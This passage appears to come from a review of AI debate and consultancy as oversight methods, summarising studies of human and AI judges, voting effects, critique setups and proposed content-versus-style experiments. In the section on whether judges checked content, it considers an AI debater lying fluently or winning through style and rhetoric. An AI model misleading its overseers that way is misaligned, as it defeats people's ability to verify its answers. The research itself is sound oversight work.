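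### Contested claims about COVID-19

People already have opinions about many subjects, unlike a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones, before and after a debate or consultancy. Both formats used GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources.

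Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The difference was clearest among people with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 56.0% after a consultancy. Among sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the results are less certain than if each session had involved a different person.

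In the consultancies, where people heard only one side, true arguments also changed their minds more often than false ones. People who had been wrong switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time when the consultant was right, while those who had been right gave up their answer 50.7% of the time when the consultant was wrong.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

The most relevant experiment for non-expert graders used topics that most people know little about. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and images of black holes.

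One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, one copy defended one statement and answered the participant's questions. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up.

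In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two more groups read debates and answered again before discussing the question with others, so their answers at that point are also evidence about debate. The last two columns of the table show how many people changed their answer.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
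|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main group's result probably overstates the benefit. With 92 people, the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so it is not clearly better than chance. Its starting accuracy was also unusually low, which left more room to improve. Across the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a smaller but more reliable gain.

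The people who changed their minds provide stronger evidence. Across the three debate groups, 35% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 16% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, the two rates were about equal, at 41% and 44% respectively.

A direct comparison between debate and consultancy is less conclusive. The main debate group finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 24. The debate group also improved by about 19 points more, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36. Average confidence rose from 58% to 68% in the main debate group and from 57% to 73% in the consultancy group, even though the consultancy group's accuracy didn't improve.

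Debate also failed to change the minds of nearly two-thirds of the participants who had been wrong. They would have done much better by asking Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, which got about 85% of the questions right without reading a debate. Recchia and colleagues recommend using open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right, as a baseline for oversight methods. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Debate could still be valuable if we have reason to think the AI might lie.

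### Voting and related questions

Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were most accurate when the researchers combined the votes of three people and gave more weight to those who were more confident. These combined votes were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate separately. Weighting by confidence made little difference, since 47 groups were right with it and 45 were right with a simple majority.

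Voting can improve accuracy even if no individual becomes better at judging. If three people are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 60%, this gives 65%, so the voting result is about what we would expect from individuals as accurate as the participants, and isn't evidence that anyone checked the arguments more carefully. Discussion among the participants didn't improve accuracy either. It went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, although people became more confident.

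The researchers also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. After the debate about supersonic policy, for example, some participants had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. The difference could easily be chance (p = 1.0 after correction).

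Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group finished with almost the same accuracy as the group that answered the question from the debate. But the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the transfer could be much weaker than it looks. Transfer matters for graders because, ideally, they would learn something from one debate that helps them judge the next answer.

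### Debates with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, but debate helps them less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate and it might mislead them. The researchers suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge doesn't have.

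Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate that is closer to a critique. One AI wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Neither of the first two had to defend a position it thought was false. The researchers measured the judge's performance like this:

macro-F1 = (F1 for correct solutions + F1 for incorrect solutions) ÷ 2

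Each F1 combines precision and recall, as in the earlier measure of factual claims, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

Adding the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The critic's model was better than the judge's at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough to improve the score. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. These two conditions plausibly explain the improvement, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

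Judges may benefit more from hearing a second opinion than from the exchange of arguments. A single critique helped Elasky and colleagues' judges as much as a full debate did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge sees a separate consultant argue for each answer. The judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy on easier questions, and 65.7% and 62.0% on harder ones. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant could therefore come from seeing both sides.

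### Did the judges check the content?

None of the studies with human judges directly shows that people checked the content of the arguments. An honest debater may sound more confident or write more clearly because the truth is easier to argue for, so a judge could choose the right answer from these surface features alone. This would stop working if an AI learned to lie just as fluently.

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of 24 wrong verdicts after debates between people. In nine cases, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In three, the judge gave too much weight to superficial features of the honest debater's style, and in two, rhetoric persuaded the judge. A verdict could have more than one cause. These figures suggest that style wasn't the main reason for mistakes. However, the researchers didn't analyse the correct verdicts in the same way, and some of those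 may also have depended on style.

Elasky and colleagues came closer to measuring checking by reviewing what the AI judges wrote and recording whether they worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 91–100% of their correct verdicts after a debate. In the other two, a critic made judges less likely to check. One judge worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. For the other judge, the share fell from 67% to 53%. These judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

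Their overall scores hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not have shown that they were checking less. Like a person's explanation, an AI's written reasoning may not show how it reached its verdict.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) suggests measuring how often each kind of check passes a false claim even when done properly, and how often people do the check wrongly. The chance that a false claim gets through is at most the sum of these rates. Suppose that comparing a claim with a verified quotation would miss 5% of false claims even when done properly, because some quotations are misleading out of context, and that people make a mistake in 20% of comparisons. At most 25% of false claims would then get through. Measuring the two rates separately would show whether to look for better evidence or give people more training.

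To find out whether judges respond to content or persuasion, researchers could vary the two independently. They could invent an engine, so that nobody knows in advance which turbo comes first, and write two versions of its manual. The small turbo would come first in one version and the large turbo in the other. Two AIs would debate the order, with quotations from the manual, and the researchers would keep everything else in the arguments as similar as possible. They would also vary which side wrote more fluently and confidently. For judges choosing between answers A and B, they could then calculate:

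content effect = share who choose A when the manual supports A − share who choose A when it supports B

style effect = share who choose A when A has the better style − share who choose A when B does

If 80% of judges choose A when the manual supports A, and 30% choose A when the manual supports B, the content effect is 50 percentage points. A style effect of 5 points would then suggest that judges mostly followed the evidence. If the style effect were 50 points and the content effect 5, the debate would mainly have tested which AI wrote better.

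The car experiment applied the same idea by changing an article's facts but not its presentation. Some debates should also include an error that neither AI mentions but that checking the manual would reveal. Judges would miss this error if they only compared the two sides' arguments, but they could find it by checking the content themselves.
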